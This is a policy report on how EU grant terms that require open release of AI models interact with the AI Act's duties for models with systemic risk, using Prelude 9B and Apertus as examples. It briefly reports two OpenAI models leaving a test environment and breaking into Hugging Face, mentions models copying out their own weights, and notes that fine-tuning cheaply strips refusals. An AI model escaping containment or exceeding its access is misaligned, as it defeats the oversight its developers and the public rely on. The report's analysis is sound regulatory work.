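# Open-release requirements in public research funding and the EU's rules for AI models with systemic risk

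## Background: weights, training compute and ways of releasing a model

An open-release requirement is a term in a research grant, prize or funding programme that requires recipients to publish their results. In European programmes that fund artificial intelligence, those results can include the AI model itself. Since August 2025, the AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024, has also placed duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. It places heavier duties on the providers of the most advanced models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". A publicly funded project could therefore be required by its grant to publish a model that anyone can then copy and alter, and required by the Act to assess and reduce the risks of that same model. How much the two duties conflict depends partly on what a model is, in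 technical terms, and what happens when someone publishes it.

### What a model consists of

A language model predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. This ability comes almost entirely from its weights rather than from code that a person wrote. The weights are billions of numbers that set how strongly each unit in a large network of simple calculating units affects the others. They start out random. During training, the network predicts each next token (a short fragment of text), and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely next time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two main stages of training. Pre-training, which takes weeks or months on a very large number of chips, produces a base model that has learned a great deal but only continues whatever text it receives. Post-training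 then adapts the base model for use, for instance as an assistant that answers most questions and refuses some.

Prelude 9B, a base model, is a convenient example because so much about it is public. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of European research groups, companies and computing centres, announced it on 2 December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026). OpenEuroLLM reports that the model has 9,094,607,872 weights. Each takes up two bytes, so the weights total 18.19 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

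Someone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machine without asking anyone's permission. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose, for instance to improve its Latvian, make it draft medical notes or stop it from refusing dangerous requests. With the weights alone, they cannot find out what data the model was trained on or repeat the training.

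Researchers who have the training data can check whether a benchmark's questions were already in it, in which case a high score means little, or search it for private and copyrighted material. If they also have the training code, the settings and a supercomputer, they can train the model again with something changed. Developers often withhold these materials. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, attributes this to intellectual property, privacy, competition and worries about misuse, since the materials needed to repeat a training run would also help someone build a harmful version.

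A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. Prelude's training software saved one every 2,400 steps, or about every 20 billion tokens, which works out to nearly 500 over the full run. Each published checkpoint is a complete model that runs on its own. A lab can pick an early one and, as GeekRadar points out, look up what the training run was doing at that point, so checkpoints mostly interest people who study how models learn. A developer can also start from a checkpoint saved before the final phase and finish the training differently.

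This complicates rules about release, because publishing the checkpoints means publishing a series of models. If the developer adds a safeguard late in training, it will be missing from every checkpoint saved before then. The problem does not yet affect Prelude, because its base model has had no safety training at any stage.

### From internal use to full openness

Model releases range from closed to open, though people tend to talk as if there were only these two kinds. Solaiman's paper, which most later work on the subject follows, divides the range into six levels. The table lists the five forms of release that matter most for funding rules.

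| Form of release | What outsiders receive | What the developer can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing, except what the developer chooses to announce | Everything |
| App or paid interface | Answers to their requests, sometimes fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Watch, limit or refuse requests; change or withdraw the model |
| Gated download | The weights, after a check such as identity verification | Turn away new applicants; little about existing copies |
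| Open weights | The weights, with no check | Publish a newer version |
| Full openness | Weights, training data, code and documentation | Publish newer versions of any of these |

The paid interface is usually an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. Bengio and colleagues give Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example. They class OpenAI's GPT-5 as one step more open because customers can fine-tune it, though only on OpenAI's terms and without receiving the weights. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are open-weight models.

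A gated download is a compromise between open and closed release. Solaiman judged gating unreliable as a technical mechanism, because researchers share files with colleagues and the developer cannot see who passes them on. Gating still makes the model harder to get for people without such contacts.

Staged access is more a schedule than another level of access. The developer opens the model to successive groups, or publishes weaker versions first, and looks for problems between stages. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, which it released in four sizes over nine months. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering it on its own servers before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Staged access therefore depends on keeping the weights secure during the early stages. This is a separate skill from testing a model, and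 a university consortium may not have it.

In ordinary software, "open source" means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code. Companies often cause confusion by using the phrase for models whose weights they have published but whose training data and code they have not. Bengio and colleagues prefer to call these models "open-weight". *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report of a separate European model, makes a similar complaint, describing most leading models as either closed or only partially open, with weights available but little information on the training. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds that the benefits and risks of a release depend on which components the developer makes public. Full openness gives researchers the means to explain a model's behaviour, but the weights alone give a malicious user most of what they want.

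A model's licence may restrict its use however much the developer publishes. Meta's Llama models are free to download, but their licences restrict use. BLOOM, a multilingual model that an international research community built in 2022, came with its data and code, but its licence also limits use. A funder that asks only for an "open" model therefore hasn't specified what the developer must publish or what uses the licence must allow.

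### Why publication is final

Weights are files, and once anyone can download them, the developer no longer controls who has them. Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers usually post their models, can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant obstacle for casual misusers. Removal does not affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. Under the usual licences, the developer also cannot withdraw permission to use those copies. OpenEuroLLM, for example, released Prelude under Apache 2.0, which grants a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence to anyone who keeps to its terms.

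Flaws are also harder to fix in open-weight models. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers can correct it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only post a better version and hope that people switch, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old one. Products that other firms have built on the model also keep the flaw until those firms update them.

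When people use a model through an API, every request passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can look for suspicious patterns, cap the number of requests and cut off an account. A downloaded model runs on the user's own computer and doesn't need to send anything back, so the developer cannot monitor its use. This privacy helps a hospital that does not want to send patient records to a third party, but the developer cannot give it to the hospital and withhold it from a criminal who has the same files. Researchers are working on partial substitutes for monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, includes among its priorities tools to trace where a harmful model in circulation came from. Such tracing would help after an incident but would not let the developer see daily use.

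Hardware remains a practical limit on who can use a model after its weights are published. A model of Prelude's size runs on a single good graphics card, but the largest open-weight models need a server full of specialised chips. Solaiman is right that the weights of such a model are of limited use to somebody who cannot afford to run it. But cloud companies rent out the necessary machines by the hour, so this limit keeps out hobbyists more than well-funded groups.

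*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also concludes that the irreversibility of release makes every step before it more important. A funder or regulator that wants to set a condition on open weights has to apply it before they are released.

### Training compute

Regulators need a way to identify powerful models, preferably before release. The AI Act relies largely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but guide its enforcement, the European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Compute is useful because it combines the size of the model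 and the amount of training data into one number that a developer can estimate fairly easily.

For a large language model of the common "dense" type, in which every weight takes part in processing every token, the usual estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters (that is, weights) and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from how training works. To make its guess about a token, the network uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as much again, so four more.

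Prelude has 9.095 billion parameters, and its training run covered about 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (9.095 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP

As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The rule does not apply in exceptional cases, for example when a model above the threshold can only transcribe speech. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) confirms that the threshold was still in place in July 2026. Prelude's training took more than five times that much compute. The AI Act itself sets a second threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the law presumes systemic risk. Prelude's training compute was about one-eighteenth of that.

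A larger model does not always take more compute to train. One of the unnamed models in the Commission's worked examples has a billion parameters and took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, slightly more than Prelude, which has nine times as many parameters. A model of Prelude's size would have to train on about 183 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* describes the project's next model as a dense one with 32 billion parameters, which would need about 52 trillion tokens.

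The Commission also accepts a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the top speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually used. Prelude's training ran on 1,024 chips of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy. If each chip can do 300 trillion operations a second and achieves half of that in practice, as the Commission assumes for one common type, Prelude's pre-training takes about 41 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the upper threshold, takes a little over two years on the same chips. A European project is therefore unlikely to cross that threshold by accident, because it would first have to be granted a much larger allocation of machines.

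The compute counted towards the upper threshold is cumulative. It includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training text, unless that text is publicly accessible. It excludes safety tests and failed experiments, and the European Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30% in either direction. These rules could matter a great deal for a model near the threshold, but they could not push Prelude over it, because the extra training would have to use more than about 17 times the compute of the original run.

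Whether 10^25 is still a good threshold is disputed. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. The threshold was chosen with 2023 technology in mind. As training gets cheaper, more models far behind the frontier will cross it, perhaps including publicly funded ones.

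### The funders and the question

This report often refers to three sources of EU support. Horizon Europe is the Union's main programme of grants for research and innovation. The Digital Europe Programme pays for building up and spreading digital technology, such as computing capacity, AI and cybersecurity. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking pools money from the EU and participating countries to buy supercomputers, and allots time on them. A project can draw on more than one of these sources. OpenEuroLLM, for example, has a Digital Europe grant and reported in March 2026 that it had secured time on four EuroHPC machines (OpenEuroLLM, 2026).

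OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* promises models that are both "truly open" and "compliant" with EU rules. That promise is fairly easy to make for a model at one-eighteenth of the upper threshold. If a model is above the threshold, however, the grant may call for publication before anyone has shown that the risks are acceptable, and publication is the one step that nobody can reverse. A funder could deal with this through a release condition, a term that delays publication of the weights until a test result is in, a decision is made or a date is reached. May a funder that asks for openness attach such a condition to the most capable models, and should it?

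## What European funders require projects to publish

The standard terms of Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme do not normally require a project that trains an AI model to publish its weights. Horizon Europe requires open access to scientific articles and, with exceptions, to research data, but only recommends it for models. When a project must release weights, the requirement usually comes from the call for proposals (the document describing what the funder will pay for) or from a promise in the project's application.

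### Horizon Europe's standard terms

Recipients of Horizon Europe grants sign a contract based on the European Commission's Model Grant Agreement. Article 17 covers publicity and the sharing of results, and Annex 5 contains the detailed rules. The Commission's *Annotated Grant Agreement* (2025) reprints the clauses with commentary for recipients.

The broadest rule is that recipients must make their results public as soon as feasible, subject to intellectual property, security rules and legitimate interests. A trained model counts as a result, but recipients may choose the format, and the Commission's examples are a website, a conference presentation and a peer-reviewed article. A team could therefore present its model at a conference without releasing the weights and still comply with this rule.

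The open-science rules in the same annex are more specific:

| Output | Standard duty | Room to keep it closed |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed article | Open access from the day of publication | None, though the team need not write one |
| Research data from the project | A data management plan, deposit in a repository, open access by default | Wide, if the plan gives the reason |
| Materials needed to check an article | A description, and how to get access | Open access only recommended |
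| Software, algorithms, models | None beyond the general duty to share results | Open access only recommended |

The European Research Executive Agency (REA) manages many of these grants. According to REA's *Open science in Horizon Europe*, researchers do not have to write an article. If they do, they must put a copy in a trusted repository, where anyone can read it immediately and reuse it with credit.

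An article about a language model usually reports test scores that nobody can check without the model. The contract requires the researchers to describe whatever a reader would need to validate the conclusions, including versions and settings where relevant, and to explain how to get access to it. They don't have to give everyone that access. A particular call can also oblige them to let others check the results, but the European Commission accepts that they may do so under a confidentiality agreement. Another laboratory could then test the weights without the public being able to download them.

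For research data, the team must write a data management plan, normally within six months of signing the grant, and deposit the data by the end of the project. Open access is the default, and a team that departs from it must explain why in the plan. The repository can then keep the dataset closed and show only a description, so that other researchers know it exists.

*Open Science in Horizon Europe* (2022), a quick guide for researchers, also lists sharing models and software among the recommended practices. These recommendations can still affect who gets funded, because REA tells applicants that explaining how they will follow them will raise their evaluation score. If an applicant promises open weights, the promise will probably end up in Annex 1 of the contract, which describes the project's tasks, and the funder can check whether the project has carried them out.

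The standard terms can make the open release of a model compulsory in one situation, a public emergency. If the call includes the relevant clause, the funder can then demand immediate open access to any research output, and Annex 5 counts models as research outputs. The only stated exception is for recipients whose legitimate interests would suffer. They must instead license the output, on fair terms, to organisations that need it to deal with the emergency. The drafters probably had vaccines and virus samples in mind. The clause has no separate exception for security, which would be a problem if AI misuse had caused the emergency.

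### Reasons for keeping results closed

A recipient can keep research data closed to protect its legitimate interests, including a plan to sell the results. It can also cite data protection, privacy, confidentiality, trade secrets, intellectual property, the EU's competitive interests, security rules or another duty under the grant. The Commission says that in projects involving the EU's strategic assets, autonomy or security, recipients should keep data closed if opening them would put any of these at risk.

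Security is therefore on the list, but "security rules" here refers mainly to the contract's provisions on sensitive and classified information, which is narrower than someone worried about AI misuse might expect. EIT's *Annex 5 Specific Rules* (2022), the version of the annex for grants from the European Institute of Innovation and Technology, contains the wording. If sensitive information comes with a security recommendation that restricts disclosure, the recipient needs the funder's written approval before publishing. EU classified information has stricter rules. All of these restrictions apply only if an authority has already identified the information as sensitive.

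These exceptions apply to data. A team with no duty to publish its model weights can withhold them without an exception. The difficulty arises when a funding call requires open weights, because the clause that makes such call conditions binding contains no exceptions of its own.

Suppose such a team tests its model shortly before release and finds that it gives real help with making a pathogen more dangerous. Nobody foresaw this, so nobody has issued a security recommendation. The team's best argument would probably be the Commission's comment that recipients may not share results at all where doing so conflicts with another duty under the grant. One of those duties is to obey EU law, so the argument is strong if release would breach the AI Act. If the model is well below the Act's upper threshold, the team may have little to cite except its own "legitimate interests". The Commission's examples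 of those interests are mostly commercial, so a company that wants to sell its model has a more explicit reason to withhold it than a university that fears misuse.

The funder's own powers have a similar gap. If the call provides for it, the funder can object to the sale or exclusive licensing of results to an organisation in a non-EU country that has not joined Horizon Europe. It can do so for up to four years after the project, and security is one of the permitted grounds. This power does not cover open licences, because they are not exclusive. The Commission could therefore stop a consortium from selling its model to an American company, but could not use the same clause to stop that company from downloading an openly licensed model for free.

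If a call restricts participation for security or strategic reasons, a further clause in the standard annex requires recipients to get prior approval before granting any licence, exclusive or not, to organisations in countries that the call excludes. Publishing weights under an ordinary open licence grants a licence to everyone, including those organisations.

### Whether weights count as research data

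If weights are research data, Horizon Europe requires open access to them by default. If they are not, it only recommends it.

Model weights can reasonably be argued to count as research data. REA defines research data as "information (facts or numbers)" that people collect to examine and use as a basis for reasoning or calculation. Weights are numbers, and running a model means calculating with them. The duty covers digital data that the project generates, and the Commission includes older data that a team has processed systematically. Training could count as an extreme form of such processing, since it turns trillions of words into a few billion numbers. Some researchers also study weights directly, for instance to work out how a model stores facts.

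The wording of the annex suggests that model weights don't count as data. It defines research outputs as publications, data "or other engineered results and processes", and lists models in that last group, next to software and algorithms. The Commission also recommends that recipients apply the data rules to outputs other than publications and data. There would be little point in recommending this for models if the rules already bound them. Developers also make weights mostly to run them, so weights are more like software than like a table of measurements.

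Scientists also call a set of climate equations a "model", and the people who drafted the annex may not have been thinking about language models. That slightly weakens the argument from the wording, but nothing in the contract suggests that AI models belong in a different category from other models. The weights of a finished model are probably not research data.

Checkpoints are harder to classify. If a project saves hundreds of them to study how a model learns, they fit REA's definition fairly well, because they are collected for examination. Training logs and test scores fit it easily, as does training text that the project has cleaned and filtered. Horizon Europe therefore comes closest to requiring the release of training data, which raises the most copyright and privacy problems, and lets the project decide whether to release the finished weights, which most users want. The exceptions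 will often let a team keep much of the training data closed as well.

### The call behind OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM's grant comes from the Digital Europe Programme, whose standard terms require much less than Horizon Europe's. Projects must still share their results as soon as feasible, with similar limits, but Horizon Europe's open-science rules do not apply. Any further requirements have to come from the call for proposals.

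*Communication, Dissemination and Exploitation Strategy* (Ramírez Sánchez, 2025), the project's outreach plan, lists the project as an SME support action, a grant meant to help small and medium-sized companies, from a 2024 call. These details and the project's aims point to one topic in the European Commission's February 2024 call document, *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence*. The topic was titled "Making available a high performing open-source European foundation model for fine-tuning" and had a budget of €25 million. The whole project costs €37.4 million, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. Grants under this topic covered only half of a recipient's costs, or three-quarters for smaller companies.

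Unlike Horizon Europe's standard terms, this call explicitly mentions weights. The Commission wanted "all relevant components" of the model, including anonymised training datasets, algorithms and weights, and complained that existing open-source models did not come with all of them. It also wanted an open licence so that as many European companies as possible could build on the result.

The next sentence of the call is hard to reconcile with this. A European body that no outside country controls would license the model and its components to "European actors meeting the necessary conditions", to take account of security concerns. That describes a gated download limited to European applicants. The call does not explain what the concerns were. The topic also had security restrictions on participation, so OpenEuroLLM's contract may also include the clause about prior approval for foreign licences.

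The consortium released Prelude worldwide under Apache 2.0. Either the final grant dropped the call's restriction to Europe, the Commission approved a wider release, or both sides have ignored that part of the call. The EU does not seem to object. On its own page about the project, the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*, it promises "openly published data, models, and training resources" and presents this as a benefit for smaller companies.

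The call also covers safety testing, but only in outline. Applicants had to pay attention to the "performance, transparency and security of the deployable model" through suitable tests, in line with the AI Act, which was not yet in force. One indicator for judging the project is whether the deployable model's safety has been validated. The topic description does not name the tests, set a pass mark or make release depend on the results. It is also unclear whether a base model counts as "deployable", since its developers advise against using it as a chatbot. A project could release a base model with no safety testing and still meet the indicator later with an assistant built on it.

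The remaining obligations are in OpenEuroLLM's timetable, *OELLM's Deliverables*. The first weights and first training texts are due on 31 July 2026, the final texts in July 2027 and the final models in January 2028. The final training report is meant to include the details needed for "open publishing and regulatory compliance". A project normally has to account to its funder for its deliverables, so the plan to release some weights is more than a statement of intent. But the timetable doesn't specify a licence or mention intermediate checkpoints.

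### What came with Prelude

According to GeekRadar, OpenEuroLLM announced Prelude on 2 December 2026, four months after the first models were due. It released the base model with intermediate checkpoints, the training code and settings, the training logs, the evaluation results and most of the training data. It also published separate versions from before and after annealing, the last phase of pre-training, in which developers make progressively smaller adjustments to the weights and often add their best data.

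The release was not quite complete at launch, although the consortium calls it "fully open, end to end". The data for the annealing phase, the last phase of the training run, were missing. The project says it is preparing them, but outsiders cannot repeat or check that phase until they are published. The instruction-following version was also unfinished, and the consortium promised it within weeks.

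OpenEuroLLM warns users that the base model "has not been instruction-tuned, aligned, or safety-filtered" and tells them not to deploy it as a chatbot without adding safeguards. The warning is honest and fairly normal for a base model, but the Apache 2.0 licence does not require users to follow it.

Some of this openness goes beyond the call. The Commission did not list intermediate checkpoints or training logs among the components it named, though its list only gave examples. Ramírez Sánchez had already included the checkpoints in the project's plan in July 2025, along with open benchmarks and data-processing tools. On its website, OpenEuroLLM defines "truly open" as covering data, documentation, training and testing code, and evaluation metrics. The definition doesn't mention weights, presumably because the consortium took their release for granted.

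OpenEuroLLM's data have not always been fully open. In March 2026, the project's *First year progress and next steps* described the datasets in its catalogue as publicly available on European supercomputers such as LUMI and Leonardo. Files stored there are convenient mainly for people who already have accounts on those machines. With Prelude, the project put links to its data catalogue and collection on GitHub, which anyone can visit.

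The project links evaluation to release in one place. Slides by its coordinator, Jan Hajič, include the line "Models released based on evaluation results". The line appears among points about benchmarks in different languages and about keeping test questions out of the training data, so it probably means that the consortium will choose its best models for release, not that it will hold back a dangerous one.

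### Prizes and national projects

Other public funders have asked for less than the 2024 call did. In the Large AI Grand Challenge, a prize competition backed by the Commission, four European companies shared €1 million and 8 million hours of computing time on EuroHPC machines in 2024. In return, the organisers expected the winners either to release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or to publish their research findings. A winner could therefore withhold its weights and publish a paper instead. A licence that forbids commercial use is not open source as most developers understand the term. A later competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, led to EUROPA and its promise of a far larger open model.

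Switzerland went furthest, and did so without an EU call. In September 2025 two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, whose name is Latin for "open". It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, with its training code, intermediate checkpoints and the means to reconstruct its training data. Openness was the point of the project from the start. The larger version trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the usual estimate of its training compute is:

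6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is more than eleven times Prelude's figure and nearly two-thirds of the AI Act's upper threshold. A public project has already released a fully open model not far below that threshold, and a successor with twice the parameters, trained on the same amount of data, would exceed it.

Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, SPRIND, has made almost the opposite choice. The main page of its competition, *Next Frontier AI*, stresses market strategy and competitive companies, and contains no requirement to publish weights, data or code. SPRIND (2026) announced in May that it is spending €125 million over 24 months to create at least three European frontier AI labs. Up to ten teams receive as much as €3 million each in the first stage, and the three that reach the last stage can get up to €15.5 million more. Two of the ten selected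 teams are in "stealth mode", so their names are not public.

In a webinar for applicants, SPRIND listed a technical report or preprint as one possible proof of progress in the first stage, and open-source contributions as one of several possible products. The contracts with the teams set the final terms. In a smaller competition for early concepts, SPRIND left intellectual property with the teams and kept a free, non-exclusive right to use the results on request. According to SPRIND's April 2026 guidance on its challenges, contracts since March allow it to exploit or develop results only for its own purposes. That would make it difficult for the agency to publish a team's weights against the team's wishes, even if it later decided that they should be public.

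SPRIND's approach fits its aim of having its winners raise private money, which is harder for a start-up that has to give away its main asset. The Commission, by contrast, wanted OpenEuroLLM's model to serve as shared infrastructure for other companies, which it cannot do if nobody else can run it.

### Duty, condition or choice

General legal duties require only a small part of what these AI model projects release. They cover articles, much of the research data and enough information for others to check the results. The funding call required OpenEuroLLM to deliver weights, data and algorithms, while the consortium seems to have decided largely on its own to use the worldwide Apache licence and release the logs and checkpoints. The Swiss institutions chose openness when they designed their project, and SPRIND's teams can apparently keep their work secret.

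The Commission can therefore change its policy on weights from one call to the next without amending a regulation or its standard contract. In the same year, it ran a prize that allowed winners to withhold their weights and a call that asked projects to release every component. Horizon Europe ends in 2027, and in July 2025 the Commission proposed a successor to run from 2028 to 2034. Contracts under that programme will also need an Annex 5 or something like it, and the drafters will be less likely to overlook language models than their predecessors were.

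## What the AI Act requires of an open model with systemic risk

The AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk, meaning the person or body that places it on the EU market, to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. These duties are the same under an open licence, and they apply regardless of any release commitments in the grant that funded the model. The Act does not forbid publishing the model's weights.

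### How a model enters the class

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. A model counts as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once the model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

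The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold under the criteria in Annex XIII, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the rules, gives examples of these criteria: the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and individual users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission would find the user criterion hard to apply to an open-weight model, because nobody knows how many people use one and downloads are a poor guide. Still, a project that stays under 10^25 FLOP has no duty to notify anyone unless the Commission designates its model.

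The threshold is still 10^25, unchanged since the Commission issued its guidelines in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026 and refers readers to those guidelines. The Commission can change the number without a new law, and the Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the technology. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for providers, have pressed for clarity on this. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, they said they had written the safety rules for about 5 to 15 providers and warned that the threshold might soon be out of date. Their concern was probably justified, since Bertuzzi has since reported that tens of models were about to pass it.

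A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers book their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run starts. A consortium with a large enough supercomputer allocation may therefore have to notify the Commission before it has trained anything. In the notice, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains its method. If a provider fails to give notice, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk and fine the provider.

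### Contesting the classification

The provider can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception. It has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test scores, and the Commission will accept the arguments only if they "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If it accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

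This is probably the most realistic way for a public project to avoid the obligations. The Commission decides whether a model is among the "most advanced" by comparing it with others at the time of the notice, and also looks at how far its compute exceeds the threshold. A model that only just passed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026 would be well behind the leading commercial models, so its provider would have a decent case. The argument would be slightly awkward for a project that had won its funding by promising a frontier model.

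The Commission explicitly rejects the argument that a model poses no systemic risk because its provider has reduced the risk or plans to. In its view, such a model still poses the risk, and the provider must keep assessing and reducing it. That seems right for open models in particular, since anyone with the weights can try to train away any safeguards.

### Versions, checkpoints and modified copies

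The Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, so a base model, its instruction-following version and its intermediate checkpoints share one classification. A project that plans a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore probably cannot publish the halfway checkpoint as a separate model that falls under the threshold. A project that posts checkpoints while training continues may also be placing a systemic-risk model on the market before anyone has evaluated the finished version.

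Someone else who modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a significant change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model right at the threshold, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or six times what OpenEuroLLM used to train Prelude from scratch. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

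Someone who removes the safeguards and reposts the weights would therefore normally have none of a model provider's duties. The original provider must anticipate such people. The Commission shifts responsibility after very large modifications because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee their effects, which implies that it should foresee the effects of small ones.

### What changes when an open model crosses the threshold

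The duties come from Articles 52 to 55. The first two columns cover models without systemic risk. "Open-source" means the model meets the Act's conditions on licensing and publication.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
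| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
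| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No | No | Yes |

A closed model with systemic risk has the same duties as the open one in the last column.

The open-source exemptions cover only the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, lawmakers reasoned that an open model is already fairly transparent, so its provider can skip some transparency duties. But they kept the copyright policy and the public summary compulsory for everyone because publishing weights reveals little about the training data.

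Losing these exemptions would add little work for a fully open project. The European Commission wants the technical file to cover areas including the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. OpenEuroLLM published much of this with Prelude, and a similar project would mainly have to fill the gaps and put the material in the required form. A company that publishes weights but doesn't disclose how it trained the model would have to write more, although the authorities see the file only on request and must keep it confidential.

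A consortium based in the EU does not need a representative. The Swiss institutions behind Apertus would need one for a successor model above the threshold, because Switzerland is outside the EU.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the Act in 2026, did not change the 2024 exemption for open-source models, which excludes models with systemic risk. The European Commission marks amended passages in its online copy of the Act, and its *Article 53* page has no such marks. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to A&amp;O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists 11 changes, including delays of 12 to 16 months for the duties on high-risk AI systems and two new prohibitions.

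### The four duties in Article 55

Most of the work comes from Article 55. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the text, which is short and leaves a lot open.

The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harmful things. A university consortium may have to hire people for this. The Commission concedes that external evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first, and it plans to take this into account in enforcement.

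The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission mentioned cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights when it announced the start of enforcement. The duty lasts for the model's whole lifecycle, which the Commission counts from the start of the main pre-training run. The provider of an open-weight model cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, so it has to do most of its mitigation before publication.

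Incident reporting is also harder for an open model. The provider must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, but it cannot see what happens on other people's machines, so it will depend on users, researchers and the press. The Commission also counts serious security breaches as incidents, including theft of the weights and cases where a model copies its own weights out.

A recent case suggests that reporting is difficult even for a company with a closed model. OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

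The fourth duty is to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. For a publicly funded European project, that infrastructure is usually a supercomputer that many research groups share and that the consortium may not run. The project would therefore need the computing centre's help to comply.

None of the four duties in Article 55 specifies how a model may or may not be released, but the article could still prevent publication in a particular case. If a model poses a serious risk that can be reduced enough only by keeping the weights private, a provider probably could not publish them and comply. The article does not specify how far the risk must be reduced, so most providers will turn to the Code of Practice for that.

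### When a signatory to the Code may not proceed

Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to providers with Article 55 duties. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information.

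Signatories decide in advance how much of each systemic risk is acceptable, then assess the model against those criteria. They may release it only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary, and add safeguards and reassess the risks before proceeding. The risks that every signatory must consider include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

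The weakness is that each signatory writes its own criteria. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because providers still partly decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing. But signatories must report their risk assessments to the Office, so it can see the results and object. A public consortium has less commercial reason than a company to choose lenient criteria, but its grant agreement may set a delivery date for the weights, which could also push it toward lenient criteria.

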